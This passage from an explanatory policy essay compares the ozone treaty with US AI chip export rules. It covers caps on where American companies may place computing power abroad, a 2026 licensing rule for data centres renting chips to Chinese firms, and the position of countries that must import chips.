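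The 2025 rule had limits of that kind for companies with worldwide approval. An American company could place at most half of its AI computing power outside the United States, at most a quarter outside the United States and the 18 partners, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the limits would be 500,000, 250,000 and 70,000. The treaty's transfers let companies concentrate production where it was cheapest, whereas the 2025 rule limited how much of its computing power a company could place abroad.

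Compute can also cross a border without any shipment. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the treaty's definition of consumption would count the chips as Malaysia's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November 2026 rule as a way to close this gap. As Morrison Foerster explain, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. The figure is again a threshold, since the rule does not cap the total that Chinese companies may rent worldwide.

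### Countries that make no chips

Most countries have to import advanced chips, as most once had to import CFCs. The World Economic Forum says much of the world depends on a few places for chips and cloud services and has no influence over the price. The ozone treaty gave producers an extra production allowance to supply such countries, whereas the 2025 rule limited what producers could sell to them. A government that promised to protect the chips could have had its quota raised by up to 100%, to 1,580 million TPP, but the United States alone would have decided whether the promise was sufficient. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries can together block an adjustment.

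The World Economic Forum suggests that governments auction compute permits and spend some of the money on auditors and safety testing in countries that have neither. This partly resembles the Multilateral Fund, but the Fund mainly paid for replacements. A refrigerator factory could switch to another gas and keep making refrigerators, while a country that wants to train its own advanced models has no comparable substitute for advanced chips. It can still pay to use models that run elsewhere, and the 2025 rule put no new restrictions on that.
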